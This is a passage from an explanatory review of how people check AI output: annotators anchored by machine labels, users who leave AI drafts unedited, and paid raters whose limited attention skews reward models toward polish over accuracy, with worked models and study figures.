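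*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested trust more directly by giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, the more than 1,300 participating teachers in Greece were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if it was labelled as AI's. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the unfairness left after revision was 22% larger for harsh scores with the AI label, with no significant difference for lenient ones. Changing a score took the same work under either label, so effort can't explain the difference. General deference to machines doesn't fully explain it either, since that should have affected lenient scores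 too.

### Editing a machine's grammar labels

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show whether suggestions help or harm. Linguists made that comparison in the early 1990s for the Penn Treebank project, which produced a large collection of English text with grammatical labels. They found that labelling by hand took twice as long as correcting a machine's labels, and led to twice as much disagreement and about 50% more errors. Many later projects adopted the correction method.

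In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) looked more closely at two annotators who labelled words as nouns, adjectives and so on. The annotators first worked by hand and later corrected a program's labels for the same sentences. The study used two programs, one 96.4% accurate and the other 81.6%.

| Annotator and program | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy when correcting |
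|---|---|---|
| Stronger annotator, better program | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Stronger annotator, worse program | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Weaker annotator, better program | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Weaker annotator, worse program | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The suggestions helped the weaker annotator, especially when they were good, while bad suggestions made the stronger annotator worse. Each figure comes from only 25 sentences, and the annotators had more practice by the time they corrected suggestions. Correcting ten sentences took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 7.5 for one annotator and 11.5 for the other when they labeled by hand. Both said they concentrated more without suggestions, but felt that working by hand made oversights more likely.

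The stronger annotator's mistakes also changed in kind. They were fairly random without suggestions, but with the better program's suggestions they tended to match the program's frequent mislabelling of past participles as adjectives. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a value someone has already seen.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured how anchoring affects the scores of parsers, programs that work out grammatical structure. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student labelled the grammar from scratch, a second reviewed that version, and two more each reviewed the output of a different parser. Reviewers did not know where the labels came from, and they had to edit or remove a marker beside every word so that they couldn't approve a label by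 skipping it.

Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against each of the three sets of reviewed labels. The score is the share of words for which a parser identified both the grammatical relation and the word it links to.

| Starting point of the reviewed labels | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo parser's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
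| RBG parser's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well on the first set of labels, but each scored clearly higher than the other on labels that had started as its own output. Each also scored higher on labels that had started as the other's output than on the first set, because the two parsers share some tendencies.

These higher scores did not mean better labels. The fifth student compared the versions without knowing their origin and preferred the human one in 57 to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. The preference rose to 74 to 85% when a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser produced, and was slight or absent when both parsers agreed. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the labels on which several parsers agree and do the rest from scratch.

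Good suggestions may do little harm. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) found in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* that correcting a highly accurate parser's output made annotation faster and more consistent without reducing its quality. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, a study of an Alsatian dialect, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff report that annotators adjusted their effort to how good the suggestions seemed, which is sensible as long as annotators can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

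### Why agreement can rise as labels get worse

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, because when people who work separately give the same answer, it is likely to be right. That reasoning fails if the annotators have all seen the same suggestion.

Suppose a machine and five annotators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Now suppose each annotator sees the machine's answer first, copies it 70% of the time, and otherwise decides alone.

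| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 84% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five | 94% | 82% |
| How often the machine matches the vote | 77% | 98% |

Each annotator is as accurate as before, but they now agree more because they copy the same answers. Three of the five rarely make the same mistake when they work without suggestions, so the vote removes most errors. When they see suggestions, a majority usually accepts the machine's mistakes. The machine then seems almost perfect because the developer is largely comparing it with its own answers.

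Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar change in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, using 20 themes. Without suggestions, a majority of five annotators chose 40% of the labels chosen by the language model GPT-4. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels, the figure rose to between 81 and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose was 8% without suggestions and 38% when the interface had already highlighted them.

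GPT-4's measured performance rose too. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and extra labels, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them.

Assigning these themes takes judgment, so the assisted labels are not necessarily worse, but they could change a study's conclusions. "Basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in the independent labels, the fewest of any personal motive for vaccination, but 19 times in one set of assisted labels. A researcher who saw only the assisted labels would mistake the model's interpretation of the conversations for the interpretation of five people.

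A model trained on such labels learns the first machine's mistakes as if people had confirmed them. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but a consistent mistake, such as labelling past participles as adjectives, gives the next model a pattern to learn. If the developer tests the new model on labels from the same process, the test counts the inherited mistake as correct.

The choice of reference labels can determine whether an AI system seems to help. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis with and without an AI system. The X-rays came from a public collection whose labels had been used to train the system. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the system to 65.3% with it. But a panel of one radiologist and two trainees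 considered 23 of the images borderline. On the other 27, measured against the panel's labels, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance according to the main analysis.

Most of the apparent benefit came from the borderline images, where the system steered students towards the collection's labels. The study shows that accepting a suggestion can count as good judgment under one set of expert labels and as undercorrection under another. It doesn't show which labels are closer to the truth, since the panel members often disagreed with each other on the exact grade.

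### Getting a more independent judgment

One remedy is to ask people for their own answer first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text in several languages, annotators see the model's answer only after making an initial judgment. Baltay and colleagues did the same with their students. Judged by the collection's labels, seeing the AI's answer changed 184 of about 2,550 decisions from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. A developer who keeps both answers can measure how much the suggestions changed people's answers and still use the first answers as independent labels. However, annotators have to do the whole task themselves, which removes much of the saving that suggestions are meant to bring.

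Another approach is to make agreeing as much work as disagreeing. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers a suggested label but requires them to choose a label from the full list rather than approve or reject the suggestion. Reviewers can still copy the suggestion, and anchoring persisted in Berzak and colleagues' study even though reviewers had to respond to every word. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion would take the first group no more effort than accepting it.

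Developers can also direct annotators' attention to the suggestions that are most likely to be wrong. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes an interface that highlights where a model is least certain of the boxes it has drawn around objects in an image. Annotators may then stop inspecting the rest of the image. The model's confident mistakes would get the least checking, so the method depends on the model tending to be uncertain where it is wrong.

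### Measuring effort and interpreting silence

Researchers have to measure the effort of correcting to find out whether a method reduces work. In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, Sporring (2026) reviews this problem for segmentation, which means marking the parts of an image that belong to an object, such as an organ in a medical scan. People correct a machine's outline by clicking on it or painting over its errors. Researchers may measure this effort by counting marked locations, clicks, corrected objects or seconds spent, and these measures can give different results.

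Sporring describes an experiment by Benenson and colleagues in which annotators could make up to four corrective clicks in each round. Rounds with no clicks still took about four seconds, and rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three. Later rounds took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. Counting clicks leaves out this searching, the part of the work a hurried reviewer can most easily skip. Timings also depend on what researchers include. In a study of heart scans, a physician needed an average of 122 seconds per scan with a model's help and 421 without, but the researchers excluded pauses of 20 seconds or more.

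Researchers sometimes avoid the expense of human trials by simulating annotators' clicks. In another study that Sporring reviews, segmentation systems needed about 5 to 29% more clicks to reach the same quality when the simulation imitated where real people click. Researchers who use the usual simulated clicks may therefore overestimate how much effort these systems save.

The regions that people leave unmarked are harder to interpret. An unmarked region may be correct, or the person may have overlooked an error, been unsure about it or put it off until later. Sporring therefore warns against treating the absence of a correction as acceptance. If people mark only real errors, then

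share of regions marked = share containing an error × share of errors that people mark.

If annotators mark 8% of regions, a developer can't tell whether 10% of regions contained errors and annotators caught 80% of them, or 40% contained errors and annotators caught 20%.

Sporring proposes independently checking a random sample of the unmarked regions, since the marks alone don't show how many errors people missed. Suppose people mark 80 errors in 1,000 regions, and a careful check of 100 of the 920 unmarked regions finds 5 more. The developer can then estimate that about 46 errors remain in the unmarked regions, and that people caught roughly 63% of the total. This estimate is rough because the sample contains only 5 errors.

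## Users who accept an AI draft instead of explaining what they want

Unlike an annotator correcting a machine's labels, who usually has a right answer to find, someone who asks an AI system for a cover letter or a short article often has only preferences to go by, such as how formal the text should sound or how strong an opinion it should express. The system can't learn those preferences unless the user explains them by writing a longer request, asking for changes or editing the draft. Explaining takes effort, and the first draft is often already usable.

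*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) analyses this choice using the theory of rational inattention. In its model, λ is the effort it takes the user to give the system a unit of information, rather than to take one in.

### A model of how much users explain

The model describes one feature of an output, such as its length or political slant.

1. Each user has a taste θ, which is the value of that feature in the text they would write themselves. Tastes across the population follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
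2. The AI system has a prior, meaning the distribution of tastes it expects before a user says anything. In the basic version, the prior matches the real distribution exactly.
3. The user sends a message s, which equals θ plus a random error. The user chooses the error's standard deviation, σ_U, by deciding how much effort to make. A long request with examples has a small σ_U, and a hasty one has a large σ_U. The message stands for the whole exchange, including follow-up requests and edits.
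4. The system returns an average of the message and the prior mean. The more precise the message, the more weight it gets.
5. The user can instead do the work alone at a fixed cost Γ and get exactly θ.

If w = σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ²) is the weight on the prior mean, then

output = (1 − w) × s + w × μ.

For a user who says nothing, w is 1 and the output is μ, the default output. Getting exactly θ from the system would require w = 0 and an infinite amount of information. The user chooses the precision that minimizes

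loss = expected (output − θ)² + λ × ½ ln(1/w).

The first term is the mismatch between the output and the user's taste, and the second is the effort of explaining. The user works alone if even the best message leaves a loss above Γ.

Users whose tastes are close to the average accept the AI's default output, those with less common tastes explain what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes work without the AI.

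### A worked example

Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and λ = 1. The expected squared mismatch is then w(1 − w) + w²θ², where w(1 − w) comes from the random error in the message and w²θ² from the pull towards the default. Castro and colleagues solve the user's problem exactly, and with these numbers the solution is

w = 1 / (1 + √(4θ² − 3)) if θ² is above 0.75, and w = 1 otherwise.

Users within √0.75, or about 0.87, of the mean therefore say nothing. They make up about 61% of the population.

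| User's taste θ | Expected output | Expected squared mismatch | Cost of explaining | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.86 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1.50 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 2.00 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |

The user at 0.86 ends up with a larger mismatch than the user at 2.00, whose taste is much more unusual. Users who accept the default all get the same output, so their mismatch grows with distance from the mean. Beyond the threshold, explaining is worth the effort, and the mismatch falls. Users just inside the threshold, for whom the default is barely good enough, therefore end up furthest from what they want.

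A vague message would not help these users much. It moves the output towards their taste on average, but its random error also moves it in directions they don't want. For users within about 0.71 of the mean, a very vague message would increase the expected mismatch even if writing it took no effort.

The table assumes that Γ, the effort of working alone, is above 1.12. If Γ is 1, users whose preferences are more than about 1.45 from the default work alone. They make up 15% of the population, while 61% still accept the default and 24% explain what they want. If Γ is below 0.75, nobody explains, because anyone who finds the default unsatisfactory would rather do the work themselves.

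Making it easier for users to explain what they want only slowly reduces the share who accept the default. If everyone uses the system, halving λ to 0.5 lowers that share from 61% to 55%. Even at λ = 0.1, about a third accept it.

### Less variety and a shared bias

If everyone uses the AI system, outputs vary less than tastes do, and they vary even less as λ rises. In the example, the variance is 1 for tastes and about 0.53 for outputs. This homogenization occurs even though the system has an accurate prior and every user acts sensibly. If people can also work alone, a very high λ can restore some variety because those with unusual tastes stop using the system.

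Castro and colleagues also consider a system whose prior has the wrong mean, such as a writing assistant that leans slightly to the right. People who accept the default get output with the system's full bias, while those who explain what they want can offset some of it. The average output is never more biased than the system. The bias in outputs disappears as λ or Γ approaches zero and approaches the system's full bias as both grow without limit. In the example, if everyone uses the system, about 39% of a small bias reaches the average output, so a bias of 0.1 shifts the average by about 0.04.

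Users' complaints would be a poor way to detect such a bias. A small shift in the default moves it further from what some users want but closer to what almost as many others want, so the average loss hardly changes. The bias can still affect a very large number of texts.

Castro and colleagues represent censored training data as a prior that is too narrow, so the system underestimates how common unusual tastes are. It then gives less weight to users' messages, and people with unusual tastes have to explain more to get the same result. People with common tastes gain little, since most of them accept the default anyway. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the system and λ is at least 2σ², a prior slightly wider than the population's distribution of tastes lowers the average loss. They find the same pattern in simulations with smaller values of λ.

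### Training on past outputs

AI-assisted texts can end up in the training data for later systems. Castro and colleagues model an extreme version, in which each new system's prior is the distribution of the previous system's outputs. As the prior narrows, a message of the same precision has less effect, so users have to explain more to get what they want. Some stop explaining, which narrows the next prior further.

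If everyone uses the AI system, the outcome depends on how unusual the most unusual tastes are. The results below hold when tastes are distributed symmetrically and no measurable share of people have exactly the same taste.

| Distribution of tastes | What happens to outputs |
|---|---|
| Bounded, with no taste beyond a certain distance from the mean | All outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds |
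| Unbounded, with finite variance | Outputs never become identical in a finite number of rounds, but their variance may shrink towards zero |
| Heavy-tailed, with a finite mean but infinite variance | The variance of outputs stays infinite |

When tastes are bounded, so is the benefit of explaining them. Once the prior is narrow enough, any message that would make a difference takes more effort than the benefit justifies, and everyone accepts the default. If tastes are unbounded, some people will always find the default so bad that they keep explaining. The normal distribution is unbounded with finite variance. Castro and colleagues believe that its variance does shrink to zero, but they have not proved it.

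The option of working alone prevents this outcome. Nobody accepts an expected squared mismatch larger than Γ, so people with very unusual tastes always produce something close to what they want. With normally distributed tastes and a finite Γ, the variance of outputs therefore never falls below a fixed positive level. The proven lower bound is 0.15 when σ and Γ are both 1. In simulations, variety sometimes falls and recovers in cycles, as people with unusual tastes stop using the system, add variety to the next system's training data, and then return.

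Making explanation easier can also restore variety if the effort required falls fast enough, but when tastes are bounded, a slow fall may come too late. Adding human-written texts to the training data helps too, though how much depends greatly on whose texts they are. In one simulation, replacing 1% of the data with texts from people with the most extreme tastes kept the variance at 0.57, while replacing half of it with texts from people near the mean kept it at only 0.05.

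Developers don't usually train each system only on the previous one's outputs. Castro and colleagues cite research in which models avoided collapse when developers added AI-generated data to the original human data instead of replacing it. The simulations are therefore better evidence of which data preserves variety than of how fast variety will disappear.

### How much people edit AI drafts

The model predicts that many people will leave a usable draft alone. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with 1,501 British adults in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). Participants wrote paragraphs on political questions, then received AI-written paragraphs on the same questions and had to edit them until they reflected their own opinions. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs. Most edits were small, with a median similarity of 0.96 between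 the original and edited versions, where 1 means identical.

The AI model received either a participant's rating of agreement with a political proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. Separate readers rated both the participant's own paragraph and the AI-assisted one on qualities such as confidence and clarity. On 100-point scales, the two paragraphs' ratings differed by an average of 10.5 points when the model had received only the rating of agreement and 10.2 when it had received the bullet points. The difference fell to 6.0 when the model was told to improve the full paragraph and to 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. More information brought the output closer to the participant's own writing, as Castro and colleagues would expect, but bullet points were hardly better than the rating of agreement alone.

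Some people use a draft nearly whole or not at all. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examined 108 reports that security analysts finished after receiving an AI draft. A reuse score of about 50% means that the analyst rewrote the report from scratch. The median score was 96.7%, with 59 reports scoring at least 95% and 28 scoring below 75%. Analysts who rejected a draft tended to start again instead of keeping the sound parts. In the model, this happens when working alone takes little effort compared with explaining.

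Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, also found that people mostly used either a lot of AI text or very little. Participants wrote a short story or a product pitch, half of them with an AI assistant. More than 80% of that half asked the assistant for at least one complete draft. The first drafts were much more alike than the final texts, so people added variety of their own. The final texts were still more alike than those written without AI on 19 of 28 statistical tests comparing meaning and style.

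Jo and Raghavan also varied the reward, offering some participants a bonus for quality and having others compete for one based on originality. In the model, caring more about the result has the same effect as a lower λ, so people should accept less generic text. With the originality bonus, the AI-assisted product pitches were clearly more varied, and the median share of AI text fell from 87% to 67%. The results of the smaller experiment with stories went in the same direction, but the difference in variety could have been due to chance. Because the originality bonus paid participants to differ from others, it also changed what they wanted, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

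People who were used to AI sent more requests, as expected if experience makes it easier to say what they want. But they also kept more AI text, and people who kept more AI text produced more similar work. Experienced users may have kept more because they were better at getting text they liked, or because they were more willing to accept what they got.

Other studies give a rough idea of how much people explain before accepting a text:

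- In an email experiment, *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) reports that participants accepted nearly 80% of the suggestions they used without typing anything to refine them. They composed 30% of emails entirely from suggestions and made no later edits.
- In a survey of 36 writers, *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot ranged from 1 to 18 exchanges, and that most of the resulting drafts needed only polishing.

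The email figure makes participants look more passive than they were. They accepted about nine suggestions per email, and choosing between suggestions also gives the system information about what a person wants.

Medical staff differ far more in how much they edit drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on 960 notes that an AI system drafted from recordings of consultations. Physicians left 15% of them untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. But the average share of words changed ranged from 2% for one physician to 69% for another.

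Clinicians rely less on drafts when they reply to patients. In a Dutch trial, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the AI draft for 58% of 919 messages and from a blank reply for the rest. They kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in only about a quarter of all messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in hospital pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. AI also wrote only 8.2% of the words in 50 student papers, although the instructors allowed up to half, according to PsyPost's *How college students actually use AI for their writing assignments*.

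There is therefore no typical rate of editing. Clinicians have more reason to rewrite a drafted reply to a patient than participants in a paid study have to rewrite a paragraph, because the reply may depend on facts the system doesn't have and a mistake may do harm. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more carefully when more is at stake.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

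Castro and colleagues represent taste as a single number. If a text has several independent features, and the total effort of explaining them is the sum of the effort for each, the same calculation applies to each feature separately. A user might then explain an unusual preference about tone but accept the default length and structure. Castro and colleagues expect their main results to hold for several features, but they leave the full analysis to later work.

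They also assume that users know the system's prior and can predict what it will produce. Experienced users may come close to this, but others may not notice how a draft changes the impression they make. Röttger and colleagues tested whether warnings would help, such as telling users that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or preferred the AI text. But a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence in their own paragraph has gone wrong, so people might still edit more if they could see the changes.

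The clearest evidence against the model's assumptions concerns equal quality. The model assumes that the text a user writes alone is exactly what they want, and that its only drawback is the work of writing it. Participants in the study by Röttger and colleagues had already written their own paragraphs, so choosing the AI version saved them no work. They still preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Some people who leave a draft unedited may therefore think it is better than anything they would have written.

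The AI versions made writers seem more confident and more extreme in their politics, rather than simply moving them towards the average. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. The AI-assisted paragraphs were also more alike than the participants' own on most of the 29 qualities that readers judged. This pattern fits a system with a biased default better than one whose default is the population's average taste.

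The entropy formula for the effort of explaining is convenient, but it is a strong assumption. It implies that a very short message takes almost no effort, whereas a real user first has to stop reading, decide what is wrong and start typing. If starting took a fixed amount of effort, more people would accept the default and fewer would explain only a little. The security analysts' all-or-nothing behaviour is consistent with such a fixed effort, though it doesn't show that one exists.

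### Learning from edits

Developers can train a system on the changes people make to its drafts. These edits come from ordinary work, so developers don't have to pay annotators for them. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that describes a user's preferences in words, such as "bullet points" or "informal". When a user edits a draft heavily enough, a language model infers a preference that would explain the changes. The system stores this preference and reuses it for similar documents.

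If the user makes few or no changes to a draft, the system stores the preference it used to write that draft. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because a language model asked to explain why the user made no edits would wrongly conclude that the user had no preference. But the rule also treats a lack of edits as confirmation that the preference was right. The system starts with no stored preferences, so if a user accepts its first draft to save effort, the system stores an empty preference and may reuse it for the next similar document.

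Gao and colleagues tested the method on a user simulated by GPT-4. The simulated user checked whether each draft met its preferences and edited any draft that didn't. Editing took no effort, so it had no reason to leave a poor draft alone. The tests therefore can't show how well the method works with people who put up with small mismatches.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three ways to learn from the same edits. A developer can train the system to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the original, or to produce drafts that need fewer changes. These methods treat an unedited draft very differently:

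| Training method | What an unedited draft contributes |
|---|---|
| Imitate the final text | The draft becomes an example of what to write |
| Prefer the final text to the draft | Nothing, because the two texts are identical |
| Reduce the amount of editing | The draft gets the best possible score |

Misra and colleagues argue that edits should be of reasonable quality because users have a stake in the result. Users in the model by Castro and colleagues also have a stake in the result, but most users in the worked example leave the mismatch uncorrected. The theory in *Principled Fine-tuning* also assumes that, for any draft, there is some chance the user will turn it into the ideal text. This assumption is false for a user who always leaves a nearly right draft alone.

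Misra and colleagues studied what can happen when people correct only some of a draft's faults. They used a language model to simulate "strong" users, who edited each draft to meet all of their preferences, and "weak" users, who edited it to meet only some of those preferences. They trained systems on one kind of user's edits and then measured how much a strong user had to edit the drafts, relative to their length.

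| Training method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For summaries, imitating weak users' edits was hardly better than no training. The effect was much smaller for emails. With weak users, learning from preferences worked better than imitation because a partly corrected text is still better than the original. With strong users, however, it did worse than no training for summaries. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries. The weak users did not consider whether an edit was worth the effort, so these results apply to incomplete edits, not to users who give no feedback.

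A user who asks the AI for changes gives more information than one who only edits the draft, but developers have had mixed success in learning from these requests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that drawing on users' objections could bring a new answer closer to what they wanted, but that their messages were noisy as training data.

### What an unedited draft reveals

In the worked example, a user with a taste of 0 and a user with a taste of 0.8 both accept the default, so the edit cost is zero for both. A developer who concludes that both are fully satisfied is right only about the user at 0. Given the users' incentives, the developer can conclude only that each user's taste is within 0.87 of the default. This rules out unusual tastes but doesn't show which way the draft should change.

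The data may also leave out the users whose feedback would be most informative. If Γ is 1, the 15% of users with the most unusual tastes work without the AI and leave no edits. About 72% of the remaining users accept the default without comment. The developer would think the system satisfies nearly three quarters of its users, and would get detailed information about tastes only from the rest.

Other signs of approval can make users seem less satisfied than they are. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers developers who record whether users copy a chatbot's answer. People may be satisfied with an answer and still have no reason to copy it, so not copying is only weak evidence of dislike, much as leaving a draft unedited is weak evidence of approval.

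Developers could learn more from users who accept a draft without comment by varying the drafts. In the model, if the system offers a draft at 0.5 instead of 0, the user at 0.8 still accepts it, but a user at −0.8 is now 1.3 away and explains what they want. The developer can then tell apart two people who had both accepted the usual draft. However, some users get a draft that suits them less well and have to do more work.

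A system can also learn the wrong lesson from acceptance when people like one quality of a draft but dislike another that comes with it. Röttger and colleagues trained reward models to choose drafts that made writers' political views seem less exaggerated. This reduced the exaggeration by more than half, but people then preferred the AI text to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The chosen drafts also made writers seem less confident and less clear, which most writers did not want. Participants had said they disliked seeming more extreme, but a system trained only on which drafts they accepted would probably learn to exaggerate their views again.

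## Paid raters who compare two chatbot answers

Developers pay people to make many of the comparisons used to train reward models. These raters judge answers to other people's questions, one pair after another. They don't need the answers themselves, as people who edit an AI draft usually do, so they have less reason than users to check an answer closely.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid raters 30 pence to read a request and two answers and score each answer from 1 to 5. The median rater earned more than £13 an hour, and so spent less than about 1.4 minutes on each pair. Some requests were for a summary of a news article, which a careful rater would also have to read. Other raters earned 60 pence per pair for marking several kinds of error. They were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but at that hourly rate they typically spent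 less than about 2.8 minutes on each pair.

### How often raters agree

Most comparisons have no answer key, so developers judge raters' work partly by how often two people make the same choice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four texts. Pairs of labellers agreed 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Pairs of researchers agreed about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

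Two raters who each chose between two answers at random would agree 50% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and with the researchers 77% of the time on one subset. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers found only 63% agreement in an early project.

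Newer figures cover a similar range. *HREF* (2024) found average agreement of 67.0% across 11 kinds of task, and *RMB* (2024) found 70% agreement for judgments of helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. *TaP* (2025), which also let raters declare a tie, found agreement close to 80%.

These rates depend partly on how hard the pairs were to compare. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when one was clearly weaker. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the original disagreement may have come from incomplete checking, since discussion can reveal a mistake that one person missed, although it can also pressure people to conform.

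People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If they had settled preferences and mistakenly chose against them at a constant rate, that rate was one in five. Some may have had no settled preference.

Agreement rates also give a rough idea of raters' accuracy. If every pair has one better answer and each rater independently finds it with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then means that p is about 75%, and agreement of 77% means about 87%. These estimates depend on the raters' independence, because two raters who both prefer the more confident answer will agree whether or not it is right.

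### When mistakes average out

Careless choices cancel out in a large dataset, as many developers hope, if raters make mistakes at random and equally often on every kind of pair.

Suppose raters judge 70% of pairs carefully and choose at random on the other 30%. If a careful rater would choose answer A with probability P, the developer sees A chosen with probability 0.7P + 0.15. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that into a smaller difference in scores:

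| True difference in scores | Careful raters choose the better answer | All raters choose the better answer | Fitted difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 1.64 |

The score differences between answers all shrink, but the better answer still scores higher. The developer can still detect a small difference by paying for about twice as many comparisons. Smaller scores also do limited harm in training. If they all shrink by the same factor, the developer can reduce the penalty for drifting from the earlier model by that factor and get the same chatbot.

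Taking a majority vote also helps when mistakes are random. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If every labeller and researcher had independently picked the better summary with the same probability, agreement would have risen to about 78%. The result is consistent with many of the errors being independent, but the comparison can't reveal errors that labellers and researchers shared.

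### When raters check some qualities more than others

Random mistakes are the least harmful result of limited effort. But a rater can judge an answer's tone in seconds, while checking its facts may take many minutes, so raters who save effort will tend to neglect accuracy more than tone. This changes what the reward model learns.

Suppose an answer's value is a weighted sum of several qualities. On quality i, answer A is better than answer B by d_i, and the quality's true weight is w_i. A careful rater would judge the overall difference to be the sum of w_i × d_i. A rater who only partly examines a quality gets an uncertain impression of it and sensibly discounts that impression. On average, the rater perceives a difference of a_i × d_i, where a_i is the attention paid to that quality, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete check).

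Liu and colleagues show that when a reward model adds up weighted features, fitting it to comparisons amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers. The regression recovers the weights on which raters acted:

fitted weight of quality i ∝ w_i × a_i.

If raters attend equally to every quality, all the weights shrink by the same proportion and the order of answers stays the same. Uneven attention gives the reward model a different objective.

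Rational inattention gives a formula for a_i in the standard case, where differences follow a normal distribution and the harm from a misjudgment grows with its square. Maćkowiak and colleagues derive it for a manager who sets a price under changing market conditions. For a rater, the harm left after partial checking is w_i² × σ_i² × (1 − a_i), where σ_i is the typical size of the difference in quality i. The effort is (λ_i/2) × ln(1/(1 − a_i)), where λ_i is the attention cost for that quality. The total is smallest when

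a_i = max(0, 1 − λ_i / (2 w_i² σ_i²)).

Raters therefore focus more on qualities that matter more, vary more or take less effort to check. If checking a quality takes more than a certain amount of effort, they ignore it completely.

The numbers in the following example are an illustration, not measurements. Both qualities have σ = 1.

| | Accuracy | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| True weight w | 2 | 1 |
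| Attention cost λ | 6 | 0.4 |
| Attention a | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Fitted weight w × a | 0.5 | 0.8 |

These raters consider accuracy twice as important as polish, but a reward model fitted to their choices gives polish more weight than accuracy. If one answer is a unit more accurate and a unit less polished than another, it is better by 2 − 1 = 1 by the raters' own weights, but the reward model scores it 0.3 lower.

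Adding more raters makes this worse. In the example, a single rater chooses the truly better answer about 38% of the time. If the raters' impressions vary independently, a majority of three chooses it about 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 10%. Voting averages out the random variation that sometimes leads a single rater to the right answer.

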